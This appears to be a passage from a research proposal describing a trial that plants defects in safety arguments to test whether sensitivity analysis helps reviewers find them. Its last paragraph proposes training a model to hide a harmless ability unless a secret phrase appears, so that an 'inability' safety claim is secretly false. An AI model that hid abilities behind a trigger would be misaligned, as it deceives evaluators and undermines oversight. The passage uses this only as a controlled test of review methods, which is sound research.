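Hiding known defects in safety arguments and seeing who finds them would be a direct test of whether sensitivity analysis helps. The organizers would need realistic arguments that independent experts had already checked. They would make several copies of each argument. Some copies would each contain one defect, and the rest would be unchanged to measure false alarms.

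The defects should include both faults in a single leaf and faults that several leaves share. In one version, the user trial might have tested an earlier model. In another, all three evaluations might have stopped at the same small token budget, with the limit mentioned only in the supporting documents. Published cases provide many realistic doubts to draw on. Diemert and Weber counted an average of 99 defeaters per case across six of them.

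The organizers would randomly assign reviewers to three groups. One would review the argument without numbers, one would also run an ordinary sensitivity analysis, and one would follow the five-step procedure. Every group should get the same time, since extra hours alone might help a group find more defects. Each reviewer would then list the three problems most worth investigating, and judges who did not know the reviewer's group would check whether the planted defect was among them.

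Comparing the second and third groups would show whether looking for shared assumptions helps. If the procedure works as intended, its advantage should be largest for shared defects. If the group without numbers does equally well, the calculations are not worth the effort, at least for finding faults.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers without numbers find half of the defects and the procedure raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 93 reviews of defective arguments in each group. Twenty-four reviewers per group could provide 96 by checking four arguments each, but the trial would need more than that because one person's results tend to be similar across arguments. Under Diemert and Weber's assumptions, scoring an argument of 23 nodes takes about an hour, so using small arguments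 would keep the reviewers' time reasonable. A later trial could test whether the results hold for arguments with several hundred nodes.

AI safety arguments also allow a stronger version of the trial. The organizers could train a model to hide a harmless ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, then ask an evaluation team to write an honest inability argument about it. The top claim would be false, and only the organizers would know. They could then check whether reviewers' confidence numbers are lower for this claim than for similar claims about models that truly lack the ability.
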